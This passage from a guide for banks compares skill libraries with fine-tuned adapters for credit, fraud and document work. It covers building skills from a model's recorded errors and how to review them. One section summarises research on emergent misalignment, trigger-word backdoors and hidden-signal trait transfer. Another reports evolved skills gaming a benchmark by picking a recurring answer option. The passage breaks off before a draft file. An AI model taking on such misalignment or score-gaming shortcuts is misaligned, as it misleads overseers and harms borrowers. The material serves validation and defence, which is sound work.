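Skills save less money than proponents suggest. Yim and colleagues paid under $12 in model fees for a first library and a further $89 to $135 to refine it. That is cheap, but so is fine-tuning for half an hour on one graphics processor. People's time costs far more under either method, because people must label the cases, check the results and write the validation report. Skills are cheaper mainly when rules change often. Airbnb's customer-support skill took one or two engineer-days to build, according to Bako and colleagues,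 and staff maintain it by editing text and data. However, it takes about 90 seconds per case, compared with eight or nine seconds for the company's existing assistant, because the agent searches and reads articles before it answers.

A skill library frees a bank from lock-in in a narrow sense, because the bank owns the text and can move it to any model, but it has to re-establish the benefit on each one. Swadha and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a skill that an AI agent had written by studying another model's adapter. Llama's success rate in a text-based household game rose from 5% to 55%, although the adapter itself could not load on that model. A library can also do harm on a new model, as Yim and colleagues found when they gave a stronger model the skills they had built for a weaker one.

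### The case for fine-tuned weights

Banks already validate models that nobody can read rule by rule. A machine-learning model that scores transactions for fraud may combine thousands of small decision trees, and validators judge it mainly by its results on cases outside its training data. They can test a fine-tuned language model the same way if its task is narrow, such as sorting documents into 20 categories. They can count its errors in each category without having to explain how it classifies documents.

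A bank can prove that the files it is using are the ones it validated by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. This works for skill files as well as for model weights, though defenders of fine-tuning cite it as an advantage of weights. The bank usually can't hash a vendor's base model, and if it fine-tunes a closed model through the vendor's service, it normally doesn't receive the resulting weights either. The ability to verify the model therefore comes from running an open-weight model on the bank's own machines, with or without an adapter.

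The bank also has to keep the file and its settings. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026) compared smaller models with an adapted model that Mastercard already had in production. The research record they kept for that model included its outputs but not the adapter, the exact version of the base model or the settings for running it, so they could confirm its score but could not reconstruct the model.

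Fine-tuning can shorten prompts, which matters at high volume. If a bank classifies a million documents a month, a 2,000-token skill adds two billion input tokens a month. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) describes training an adapter to imitate the answers a model gives with the skill text in its prompt, then leaving the text out. Fine-tuning does not always shorten the prompt, however. Huang and colleagues kept the full extraction rules in the prompt even for their fine-tuned models.

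A single adapter also removes the selector, and with it the risk of adding the wrong skill file to the prompt or leaving out the right one. *Skill-to-LoRA*, however, trains a separate adapter for each skill and loads them as needed. This requires a selector again, and a wrong adapter is harder to spot than the wrong file in a prompt.

The remaining argument for fine-tuning concerns tacit judgement, which experts exercise reliably but cannot fully put into words. Training on examples can pick up patterns that nobody has written down. Yim and colleagues accept that skills are limited in this respect and say they suit codified work better than fraud investigation. In lending, this strength of fine-tuning is partly a weakness, because a US lender will struggle to give the required reasons for a refusal that rests on a pattern no one at the bank can state.

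### Results of direct comparisons

The table compares text in the prompt with an adapter or other change to the weights of the same base model. In the Mastercard study, the models extracted merchant names, addresses and other fields from card-transaction text. Khaybullina gave both versions of a model the required answer format and tested them on financial tasks. Swadha and colleagues compared skills and adapters mostly on tasks with invented rules, and *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) used the household game. F1, the measure in the first row, combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of true values the model found.

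| Task | Base model | Text in prompt | Changed weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant details (F1) | Qwen3.5-4B | 75.8% | 96.6% | Huang and colleagues |
| Correct calculator expressions | Qwen3.5-4B | 48.0% | 82.7% | Khaybullina |
| Tone of central-bank statements | Qwen3.5-4B | 80.0% | 84.0% | Khaybullina |
| Choice of financial tool | Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | Khaybullina |
| Fee calculation | Qwen3.5-4B | 53.1% (best skill) | 69.8% | Swadha and colleagues |
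| Ticket triage by a made-up rule | Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3% | 100% | Swadha and colleagues |
| 323 tasks that depend on a skill | Qwen3-8B | 77.0% | 68.0% | Swadha and colleagues |
| Household game | Qwen3.5-4B | 67.5% | 83.9–88.3% | *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* |

Fine-tuned weights score higher in most rows, but often against minimal prompts. Mastercard's researchers used two fixed prompts, and Khaybullina's prompt added only the answer format. Neither study tested a skill library built from the model's recorded errors, which can raise scores well above those from a plain prompt. Mastercard's researchers also chose the best version of each adapter by its score on the test cases, which slightly inflates their result but can hardly explain a gap of 21 points. Khaybullina's test had 75 questions per task, so the gain on tone amounts to three answers. Tone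 is the task in her set closest to tacit judgement, and this small gain gives only weak support to the argument for fine-tuning.

In the 323-task comparison, the adapter learned from answers that the same model gave with the skill in its prompt, so it had little chance of surpassing the skill. It kept 58% of the skill's benefit. A bank that compiles its approved skill files into an adapter should therefore not assume that the files still describe what the model does.

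Every base model in the table is small. On the fee task, the small model failed even when given the correct rules, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a stronger commercial model, scored 95.8% with a skill of the same kind. If a bank rents a capable model, the adapter's advantage on such calculations may disappear.

The number of labelled cases also matters. When Swadha and colleagues allowed only 32 examples, a written skill beat an adapter trained on the same 32 in five of six tasks. On one of them, a table of codes, the skill scored 99.9% and the adapter 30.2%. They ran each condition once, so small differences mean little, but this one is large. The result is relevant to rare credit errors, for which a bank may have a few dozen examples and no prospect of getting thousands.

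Average scores can hide different kinds of failure. In the household game, Swadha and colleagues' adapter won 81% of games and their refined skills won about 66%, but the adapter lost every game that required two objects, while the skills won between 35% and 43% of them. A credit validator who compared only overall accuracy could miss that the more accurate system fails on every borrower of a certain type.

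Other financial results for adapters are more modest. In *V-FiLLM* (2026), the best adapter raised the number of correct answers from 73 to 77 out of 90 on the questions used to choose its settings, and from 27 to 32 out of 100 on a separate set about company reports. The documentation of FinLoRA, a project that tests adapters on financial tasks, reports large gains on professional exams and concludes that training turns a general model into an expert "that complies with regulations". Exam scores cannot support that conclusion, because a candidate who passes an exam on credit regulation may still break the rules at work.

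None of these studies compares a mature skill library with an adapter on real credit assessments, so the bank would have to run that comparison itself.

### How opaque fine-tuned weights are

Researchers can now recover a good deal about what fine-tuning changed, so calling all fine-tuned weights "opaque" is too strong. They usually recover the subject of the training but seldom its rules.

The adapter file alone provides some information. *W2T* (2026) found that a simple classifier could predict attributes of an adapter's training data from its weights, and that the weights also indicated how well the adapter would perform. Swadha and colleagues matched the adapter to the right document for all 37 skills in their test. But when they trained a system to translate the weights into text, its output conveyed only about one bit of the document's content, roughly the answer to a single yes-or-no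 question.

They did far better by running the adapter and training the adapted model to write out its own instructions. This recovered 90% to 93% of the written instructions when the adapter had learned to recite its skill document, but only 1% to 2% when it had learned only from answers, as an adapter trained on past credit assessments would. The method scored higher than that even with an unrelated adapter attached.

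For adapters of that kind, the team had an AI agent run the original and adapted models on the same tasks, note where they diverged and write a skill from the differences. The agent was good at finding arbitrary habits. When the researchers trained game-playing adapters to take pointless extra steps, the agent correctly stated the extra step in 10 of 12 sessions. When an adapter had learned ordinary competence at a task, a similar agent wrote equally good instructions without access to the adapter, so a plausible description may be only a good guess. The bank could use this method to expose an adapter that had learned to use EBITDA for shipping companies, but only if the test cases included such companies.

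Another approach compares the internal values that the original and fine-tuned models compute while processing text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed both models 10,000 passages of unrelated text. They averaged the differences over the first five tokens and translated the result into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". An AI agent given these words identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

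The method has serious limits for a bank. It identified specific details much less often, earning a high grade for only 30% of the models. The traces also seem to come from training on a single narrow subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents no longer identified the aim reliably, and the broad training that produces a chat assistant left few traces or none. The comparison also requires access to the internals of both models, which a vendor's interface does not provide.

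These methods are useful for checking a supplier's adapter or finding undisclosed training, but they do not give a credit officer a set of rules to approve.

### Unintended effects of narrow training and of examples

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. With GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training can also produce a model that misbehaves only when a particular word appears in the request, which ordinary testing could easily miss.

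In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Using a small adapter does not prevent this, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports the effect even with adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible. It also reports that researchers still dispute the cause, and that measured rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

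A bank that trains on sound assessments faces a smaller risk than these figures suggest. Betley and colleagues saw no such effect when they trained on secure code, and most studies of the problem have used partly synthetic data, often designed to be harmful. The practical danger is training on bad examples that nobody noticed, such as assessments from a team that routinely overstated coverage.

Reading the training data helps but may not be enough. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, from which the researchers removed any with sinister associations. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned. A bank that uses one model's output to train another therefore needs to test the result on subjects well outside lending.

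Using skills does not entirely avoid the problem, because examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, placed eight pieces of reckless financial advice in a Gemini model's prompt and then asked about unrelated matters. When the advice appeared as documents to consult, fewer than 1% of answers were broadly misaligned. When the same words appeared as earlier answers for the model to continue, the rate was 30 percentage points higher. In one test, however, telling the model to keep to the style of the documents raised the rate for the document version from zero to 68%.

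Liu and colleagues found the effect in Gemini and Grok, but not in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. In their tests, a system message that marked the material as untrusted evidence removed the effect, but a bank cannot sensibly put that label on a procedure it wants the model to follow. Worked examples in a skill file are probably more like answers for the model to continue than documents for it to consult, which is a reason to check them as carefully as the rules.

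A bad example is much easier to fix in a skill library than in fine-tuned weights. A reviewer can read the example in the library, and once the bank deletes it, the next request won't include it. If the model was trained on a bad example, deleting it from the training data may not remove its effect, and the bank has to detach the adapter or train again.

### What readable text leaves unexplained

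Finding the approved pattern in a stored prompt proves that the bank gave the model those instructions, but it doesn't prove how the model computed the answer. If the draft reports a coverage ratio of 2.25, the model may have followed the steps, used a definition it learned in training, or copied a ratio from the borrower's accounts, and the draft would look the same in each case.

Tests can narrow the possibilities. If the validator changes only EBIT, from 9.0m to 8.0m, the answer should change from 2.25 to 2.0. If it stays at 2.25, the model is probably copying. The validator can also remove the pattern and see whether the model goes back to using EBITDA. These tests show how the answer depends on the input, which is what the bank most needs to know, but they do not show how the model calculates it.

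A validator cannot read the base model's weights under either option. Khaybullina's adapter has about 21 million weights and sits on a model of roughly 4 billion, so using skills instead would have removed only about half of one per cent of the unreadable weights. The claim that skills avoid the revalidation of opaque weights is therefore only partly true. Skills do not add a second opaque component, but the bank still has to revalidate the whole use when the vendor replaces the base model.

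A skill library's readable text has a benefit that testing cannot replace, because it lets the bank check whether a wrong draft came from a wrong instruction or from the model failing to follow a correct one. The credit policy department is responsible for a wrong instruction, while a failure to follow a correct one calls for a different model, a script or a closer check. Fine-tuned weights do not separate the instruction from its execution, so the bank can only infer from the training data which of them failed.

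### A choice for each of three uses

The evidence supports a different starting point for each kind of work, and the bank can combine a skill library with fine-tuned weights if it tests the combination. In the household game, adding a 148-word skill to Swadha and colleagues' adapted model raised its success rate from 81% to 86%, but an 847-word skill cut it to 72%. None of the studies above tested these three uses side by side, so the choices below are inferences.

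| Use | Starting choice | Main reason | Evidence to collect before use | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit assessment | Skill library on a capable rented model, with scripts for the ratios | The rules are written down and change often, and the bank must give accurate reasons for a refusal | Results for the same borrowers with and without the skills, including borrowers close to each threshold | The bank must use a small in-house model that cannot apply the patterns; an adapter may then help with the steps that fail |
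| Fraud investigation | Trained model to rank suspicious cases; skills for gathering evidence and writing up the case | Recognising fraud is partly tacit, but the investigation procedure is not | Confirmed outcomes by type of fraud, and a separate check of the written case files | Too few confirmed cases to train on, or investigators who can state their reasons well enough to write patterns |
| High-volume document classification | Small fine-tuned model on the bank's own machines | Volume makes long prompts expensive, the categories are stable, and staff can label thousands of examples | Error rates by category on documents from later months, hashes of the adapter and base model, and tests on unrelated requests | Categories that change every few weeks, few labelled documents, or a volume low enough for a larger model with skills |

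## Building a skill library from a model's recorded errors

A credit officer at the invented bank could write the coverage pattern in ten minutes, because confusing EBIT with EBITDA is a familiar mistake. The officer is less likely to know what other mistakes this model makes, or how often. Yim and colleagues designed Automated Skill Distillation and Adaptation (ASDA) to find these mistakes. The method runs the model that will use the library, called the student, on questions with known answers. A second model, the teacher, analyses the student's errors and writes skill files from them. Both can be commercial models accessed through a vendor's interface.

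### From wrong answers to a first library

The first stage, called warm-up, has four steps:

1. The student answers every training question, and the software stores its reasoning along with each answer.
2. For each wrong answer, the teacher receives the question, the student's answer and reasoning, and the correct answer. It labels the subfield of finance, the type of error and the root cause.
3. The software groups the labelled errors by subfield and error type.
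4. The teacher writes one skill file for each group, and then the index.

The error type must come from a fixed list of ten, which includes choosing the wrong method, confusing two concepts, mixing up units or currencies, and overlooking a constraint. The bank would need to adapt the list to credit work. An incorrect ratio definition could count as either a confused concept or a wrong method. If the teacher uses both labels, two files end up with overlapping patterns, and someone may later correct one file and miss the other.

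The root cause has to state the missing knowledge, such as "did not know that bank policy defines coverage on EBIT", so that it can be turned into a procedure. "Reported 3.0 instead of 2.25" only describes the error. The teacher has to infer the rule because the training data contain correct answers but no worked solutions, and it may infer the wrong one. For the borrower in the example, subtracting depreciation and amortisation from EBITDA also gives 9.0m and a ratio of 2.25, but that rule fails for a company that reports "adjusted" EBITDA with restructuring costs added back. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the teacher the relevant clause of the credit policy, a step the published method does not include.

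### Fixed, broken and still-wrong cases

A first library leaves some errors in place and introduces new ones. Each round of refinement, or epoch, starts by running every training question twice, once with the library and once without. The software then sorts the questions into three groups:

- Right with the skills. These are the cases the skills fixed, together with those the student could already answer.
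- Broken, meaning right without the skills and wrong with them. These are the regressions.
- Still wrong, with or without the skills.

The selector may have loaded several files for one question, so the teacher reads the student's reasoning and names the file most responsible for each result. This attribution determines which file the teacher rewrites, but it is a model's judgment, not a measurement. The bank could check a sample of these attributions by removing the named file and running the question again.

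The coverage pass then deals with the cases the student still gets wrong. The teacher works out why a file failed to help and proposes a wider condition for use, an extra step or a new pattern. The student retries those cases with the new text, and the software accepts the update only if the share of cases recovered reaches a threshold. Otherwise the teacher tries again. If no attempt succeeds within a set limit, the old version stays. After the coverage pass, the software reruns the affected cases to find any that the updates have broken.

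The safety pass repairs the broken cases. For each file, the teacher sees the cases answered correctly with it alongside those it breaks, and narrows or removes the guidance that caused the errors. A second threshold limits how many correct answers the rewrite may lose.

Neither threshold is a strong safeguard. The coverage pass tests an update on the same cases the teacher used to write it, so a pattern that only recorded the answers to those cases would pass. In the published algorithm, the safety threshold applies only to cases the model already answered correctly, so the software could accept a rewrite that fixes no errors. Yim and colleagues give no values for either threshold, so the bank has to choose and justify its own.

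ASDA also doesn't explicitly check whether the student ignored a correct pattern or followed a wrong one. *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds this check to a similar method. A language model reads the record of each run and marks every instruction as followed, not followed or not covered (the situation never arose). The model isn't told whether the run succeeded. On one benchmark, the method repaired 20.8% fewer failures without these labels. A bank has another reason to want them, because automatically rewriting a correct but ignored pattern could change policy text that the credit department has approved.

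### One round at the bank

Suppose the bank has 100 past coverage calculations, each with an answer that a credit officer approved. The model gets 60 right without skills and 78 with the first library. The comparison looks like this:

| | Right without skills | Wrong without skills |
|---|---|---|
| Right with skills | 56 | 22 fixed |
| Wrong with skills | 4 broken | 18 still wrong |

The teacher attributes ten of the cases the model still gets wrong to ratios/wrong-definition.md. In all ten, the accounts have no line for EBIT, and the model used EBITDA because it was the closest figure available. The teacher adds a step: if the accounts do not state EBIT, take profit before tax and add back interest expense. For the borrower in the example, this gives an EBIT of 5.0m + 4.0m = 9.0m.

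The model now gets eight of the ten right, above the bank's 70% threshold, so the software accepts the update. In the rerun, the model makes one new error. It recalculates EBIT for a borrower whose accounts do state it, and includes interest income. Using the library, the model now gets 85 cases right, with five broken and ten still wrong.

The other four broken cases are covenant tests based on EBITDA. The model failed them because it followed the pattern's last line, "Do not substitute EBITDA". In the safety pass, the teacher limits that line to the policy test and adds that a covenant test must use the definition in the loan agreement. The model then answers all four correctly without losing any right answers, which brings the total to 89.

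That figure does not predict how the library will perform on new borrowers, because the teacher wrote the files from these same cases. The new step also raises a policy question about whether EBIT should include interest income. A credit officer has to decide this, because a set of correct answers may not settle it.

### Results on finance questions

Yim and colleagues tested ASDA on the 1,378 English questions in FAMMA, a benchmark drawn from university textbooks and professional finance exams. They split the arithmetic questions into 448 for training and 300 for testing, and the rest into 378 and 252. The students were Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, two small models from Anthropic, and the teacher was the larger Sonnet 4.5. For arithmetic questions, the student wrote a short program and the software ran it.

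For Haiku 3.5 they also tried two other methods that improve a prompt without changing weights. One, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), evolves whole prompts. A language model reads what happened on a small batch of cases and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on that batch, the software adds it to a pool of candidates and scores it on a separate validation set. The software picks the next prompt to rewrite from those that do best on at least one validation case, which keeps some variety in the pool. It finally returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set.

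The other method is ACE, from *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It builds a "playbook" of short entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or harmed. One component attempts the tasks, a second draws lessons from the results, and a third turns the lessons into entries, which ordinary code merges into the playbook. ACE edits entries individually because rewriting the whole playbook can destroy information. In one test of an earlier method, a model condensed 18,282 tokens of accumulated advice into 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model reached without any advice.

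| Model and method | Arithmetic | Non-arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5, no skills | 41.00% | 49.21% |
| Haiku 3.5, GEPA | 42.33% | 50.79% |
| Haiku 3.5, ACE | 44.30% | 49.60% |
| Haiku 3.5, ASDA after warm-up | 49.67% | 51.98% |
| Haiku 3.5, ASDA after two epochs | 58.33% | 55.16% |
| Haiku 3.5, ASDA after three epochs | 54.33% | 51.98% |
| Haiku 4.5, no skills | 64.67% | 57.14% |
| Haiku 4.5, ASDA after warm-up | 69.67% | 56.35% |
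| Haiku 4.5, ASDA after two epochs | 70.66% | 58.74% |

With the refined library, Haiku 3.5 answered 52 more of the 300 arithmetic questions correctly. Haiku 4.5 gained 5.99 points, or 18 questions, only three of which came from refinement. On non-arithmetic questions, it gained 1.60 points, or four questions. Yim and colleagues attribute the fall at the third epoch to overfitting, meaning the files had become too specific to the remaining training errors.

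After warm-up, Haiku 3.5 gained 14.39 points on multiple-choice arithmetic but only 3.73 on open-ended arithmetic. On multiple-choice questions, an extra step matched the program's result to the closest option, so a slightly wrong number could still be scored as correct. Credit assessments have no answer options, so the smaller gain is the better guide for the bank.

ACE has worked better on other financial tests than it did here. Zhang and colleagues report that it raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average accuracy by 12.8 points on two such tests, one on labelling items in company filings and one on applying formulas. Both are much narrower than FAMMA, which covers eight subfields. The gain on the labelling test shrank from 7.6 points to 0.4 when ACE had no correct answers to learn from. The quality of the bank's approved answers may therefore matter as much as its choice of method.

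### The teacher's contribution and the cost

Yim and colleagues also had Haiku 3.5 act as its own teacher. Warm-up raised its arithmetic score by 6.33 points, compared with 8.67 when Sonnet 4.5 was the teacher. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from the training data, not the stronger model's knowledge. The two gains differ by only seven questions, and the team did not test self-teaching through the refinement epochs, which produced half of the full gain. Still, the result suggests that a bank with approval for only one vendor's model could build a useful first library with that model alone.

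Most of the model fees go on refinement, because the student has to answer the same questions repeatedly. In the two epochs of arithmetic refinement, which cost $135, the student (Haiku 3.5) read 65.4 million tokens, compared with 8.07 million during warm-up. That refinement would have cost about $290 if the student's tokens had been priced like Sonnet 4.5's.

### The evidence from a validator's side

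The paper reports no separate set of questions for choosing the number of epochs. All its reported scores, including those for the first, second and third epochs, come from the test questions, and it presents the second epoch as the best. The cost of refinement also includes repeated evaluation on both the training and the test questions. Yim and colleagues therefore appear to have chosen the epoch by its test score, which makes that score somewhat too high.

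GEPA did not have this advantage. It learned from about half of the training questions and used the other half to select its final prompt, while ASDA learned from all of them. Even so, ASDA's lowest arithmetic score in the three epochs was 54.33%, 10 points above ACE and 13 above the baseline. ASDA therefore does help Haiku 3.5 with arithmetic, but probably by less than 17.33 points. The choice of epoch could account for all of Haiku 4.5's four-question gain.

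The bank can avoid the problem with three sets of cases: one to build the library, one to decide when to stop, and one that nobody uses until the end. It should also keep all of a borrower's assessments in the same set, so that it doesn't test the library on a borrower whose assessment from another year was used to build it. FAMMA has groups of questions about a shared scenario. Yim and colleagues balanced their split by difficulty and question type, which does not by itself keep a group together, so some test questions may have shared a scenario with training questions.

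The results also may not carry over to other settings. Yim and colleagues used one benchmark and one family of models, and Anthropic no longer offers Haiku 3.5 through its own interface. They left out models that reason at length before answering, which had scored between 67% and 76% on FAMMA in earlier work, or up to 86% when they also wrote code. Those scores come from a different test procedure and are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a bank with an old, small model might gain more by replacing it than by writing skills for it.

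A language model, Qwen-Max, marked the open-ended answers. When Yim and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o, the two models agreed on 99.3% of 1,104 judgements. This suggests the marks don't depend on which of the two models gave them, but both can make the same mistakes, so the bank should have credit officers mark a sample. The paper leaves open whether gains on exam questions would appear in real financial work.

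### Files written by people

People can also write skill files by hand, and on average these have worked better than files that models write unaided. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 87 tasks with and without skills written by people who knew the field. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the benchmark found a gain of 16.2 points from human-written skills and a loss of 1.3 points from skills that models wrote for themselves. In the current version, which covers 18 combinations of model and harness, human-written skills raised the average success rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the nine finance and economics tasks, the gain was 14.2 points.

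Skills that models wrote for themselves now do worse than before, lowering success by 8.1 to 11.5 points in the three combinations tested. Li and colleagues examined some of the failures. Often the model solving the task never found the files, and in other cases it relied on a file that was wrong. One generated file stated that a scan's coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them, and both runs they examined used the script without checking it. The resulting mass was wrong by a factor of a thousand, although the benchmark later accepted millimetres as well. A bank could make the same kind of mistake with accounts stated in thousands.

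Gains were much smaller in software work. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 publicly available programming skills on ten requirements each. The share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two did harm, and 92 had no detectable effect, though ten requirements per skill are too few to rule out small effects. The best skill supplied a procedure the model otherwise tended to omit. The harmful ones contained templates that led the model to ignore the task's instructions.

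The two benchmarks' results differ partly because their skills were selected differently. Li and colleagues chose tasks that need specialist knowledge and rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. The programming skills came from a public marketplace and covered work that models already do well. A pattern about the bank's own credit policy should therefore help more than one about general ratio calculations, which the model has probably already learned.

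### Why learning from errors might help

A model that writes its own skills before attempting a task has to guess where it will go wrong. ASDA instead starts from the model's past errors and known correct answers, and it tests each change. Tan and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that learning from errors matters. On 207 tasks, the models' own first drafts changed the number solved by between −2 and +5 compared with using no skills. After up to five revisions based on failed runs, the models solved 55 to 61 more tasks than without skills. But each skill was revised and scored on the same task, and revision stopped at the first success, so part of the gain comes from having several attempts.

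*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, tested whether generated skills worked on new versions of a task. Repeated revision helped when a teacher with access to human-written skills gave guidance, but not when the model relied on its own feedback. Even the best method closed only about 45% of the gap between having no skills and having human-written ones. The gap was wide because the researchers picked tasks that a model usually failed without skills but could solve with the human-written ones.

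Skills built from verified work also cause failures. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a system that compiles skills from successful runs. On a benchmark of business tasks, it reports 73 to 94 tasks won and 14 to 32 lost in each configuration. Some of the losses were on tasks for which the agent had read a skill compiled from the same task.

The most serious challenge to ASDA comes from Jin, Du and colleagues (2026). In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, they tested two methods that build skills from a model's own scored attempts. One method started from a short human-written skill of 17 to 85 words, and on five of seven benchmarks the version it evolved was no better than the original. Yim and colleagues did not compare ASDA with a short human-written skill, so a person might be able to achieve part of its gain by writing one in a few minutes.

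Jin and colleagues also show how learning from scores can go wrong. In a mathematics test, one recurring answer option was correct whenever it appeared, and the evolved skill included a rule for picking it. Accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 questions with that option but fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. The overall score rose by about 20 points even though the model had become worse at the mathematics. The bank's history could contain a similar shortcut. If nearly every shipping company in the build cases failed the coverage test, the teacher might write a pattern that treats shipping companies as failures.

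Their results are more encouraging for work that resembles credit policy. On a benchmark of standard operating procedures, a small model without a skill would execute a payment when a required condition had not been met, and no error message appeared. An evolved skill added the missing check and raised the score by 13 to 15 points in three of four harnesses. An incorrect coverage ratio of 3.0 also produces no error message. Software can catch malformed answers and crashes, so skills are most useful for mistakes that look like normal output.

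For these reasons, the bank should first ask a credit officer to write a short file of the most important rules. It should then test whether ASDA's library does better than that file on cases that neither the officer nor ASDA has used. If it does not, the short file is the better choice because it is easier to review and takes up less of the prompt. Li and colleagues found that compact skills helped much more than exhaustive documentation, which added only 0.7 points.

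### Records to keep from each build

The finished files do not show how many attempts they took or which cases shaped them, so a validator also needs the build history. The bank can't always recreate that history later, because the vendor may have withdrawn the model.

| Record | Contents | Use to a validator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Inputs, approved answers, and the set each case belonged to | Confirms that test cases stayed out of the build |
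| Labels | Subfield, error type and root cause, with any corrections by staff | Shows whether each pattern addresses a real and recurring error |
| Prompts and settings | Instructions and exact versions for the student, teacher, selector and judge | Allows a rerun while the models are available |
| Outputs | The student's answers with and without skills, and the files loaded each time | Allows the bank to recount fixed and broken cases |
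| Drafts | Accepted and rejected versions, the reason for each change and the score at each attempt | Shows how hard the software searched before a draft passed |
| Thresholds and stopping rule | Values, who set them and when | Shows whether the bank changed the standard after seeing results |
| Test results | Every score in every epoch, including the poor ones | Prevents the bank from reporting only the best epoch |

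Teams are more likely to throw away rejected drafts than any other record. If the teacher needed 20 attempts to pass a threshold on ten cases, the successful draft may have passed by luck, and only the rejected drafts show how many attempts it took. They also save work, since the next builder can see which wordings have been tried and what they broke.

Tan and colleagues' system keeps a particularly useful record. Before each run, it records the suspected cause of the skill's failure and what the edit should change, then compares the prediction with the result afterwards. At the bank, the system might predict that limiting the ban on EBITDA to the policy test will fix four covenant cases and affect nothing else. If those cases recover but the model's drafts still don't follow the new line, the explanation was wrong even though the score improved. GEPA's software also records which earlier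 prompt each candidate came from, so a reviewer can trace a sentence back to the version that introduced it.

### Customer data in worked examples

The teacher writes worked examples from real credit files, so it can easily copy a borrower's name or figures into a pattern. The harness then adds that pattern to prompts about other companies. An analyst assessing one company might see a competitor's unpublished earnings, or the model might quote them in the assessment. A vendor that stores the library would also hold the data.

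Removing a company's name often isn't enough to hide its identity. In a small town with one port operator, "a port operator with EBIT of 9.0m" identifies the company. The safest approach is to remove identifying details before the teacher sees the case and to require invented figures in every example. The invented figures must still illustrate the mistake. For example, with EBIT of 6.0m, EBITDA of 8.0m and interest expense of 2.5m, coverage is 2.4 on the bank's definition, which uses EBIT, and fails the minimum of 2.5. Using EBITDA by mistake gives 3.2, which passes.

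The bank can then use code to compare every name and number in a draft with the build cases and reject any distinctive match. Li and colleagues use a similar automatic check to reject skills that contain a task's file names, particular numbers or expected outputs, because such skills would give away the answer. One check could therefore protect both customers and the validity of the test. It would miss a paraphrase such as "the region's largest ferry company", so a person has to read the examples too.

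An overall safety score is a poor substitute for that reading. Zhong and colleagues had a language model rate generated skills on six risks, including data and privacy, and averaged the ratings. The skills scored about 94 out of 100. With such an average, a skill that exposed a customer's accounts but was otherwise harmless could still score above 80.

The build records also need protection because they contain the original cases, and rejected drafts may include details missing from the final file. The bank can store these records separately under the access rules for credit files and refer to each case in the library only by a number. Zhang and colleagues point out that readable entries make it possible to remove particular information for privacy or legal reasons. But deleting an example from the current file leaves it in earlier versions, in stored prompts and possibly with the vendor.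 If a retention rule covers one of those versions, deleting the customer's data from it may break the rule.

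## Reviewing skill files before they are approved

The build produces a draft library for the invented bank, and a language model wrote most of its text. People have to read this text and decide whether it states the bank's policy correctly before it enters prompts about real borrowers. Tests after the review check whether the model follows the text and whether its answers improve.

### Who reads the files and what each person signs

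Yim and colleagues divide the work among credit-risk officers, compliance staff and engineers. A bank that applies the principles of SR 26-2 would add an independent validator who did not help build the skill. In the order below, the engineer goes first so that a credit officer does not spend an hour on a package with a broken script.

| Order | Reader | Reads | Signs that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineer | Scripts, headers, file paths, permissions and the results of automatic checks | The package is complete, and each script does what its description states and nothing else |
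| 2 | Credit officer who owns the patterns | Every pattern, next to the current credit policy | Each rule matches the clause it cites, and each worked example gives the right answer |
| 3 | Compliance officer | Every pattern, for its effect on refusals, excluded uses, customer data and record-keeping | Following the text would not break a law or an internal prohibition |
| 4 | Independent validator | Build records, conflicts between files and a sample of the signed patterns | The earlier reviews were adequate, and the test plan covers the doubts they raised |

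Each signature should name an exact version, and a stored fingerprint of the files can reveal later tampering. If the credit officer edits a pattern, it goes back to the engineer for the automatic checks. At this stage, nobody certifies that the library improves the model's answers.

Software can find many simple faults before anyone reads the files. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, ran 31 automatic checks on 138,133 public skill files and found at least one defect in 91.8% of them. The most common, in 52.3%, was a description that gave no guidance on when to use the skill. Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, compiled a list of 26 authoring faults from online advice and found an average of 10.5 per file in 238 popular files. These figures mostly measure departures from advice, not harm. In a keyword-search test, Zhang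 and colleagues found that skills with sound descriptions came up first 88.5% of the time, and those with faulty descriptions 82.6%.

### A coverage file with four planted defects

Suppose the credit committee's increase in the minimum coverage ratio, from 2.5 to 2.75, took effect on 1 September 2026. Two weeks later, the credit officer receives this draft:

```
Pattern: wrong earnings figure in interest coverage
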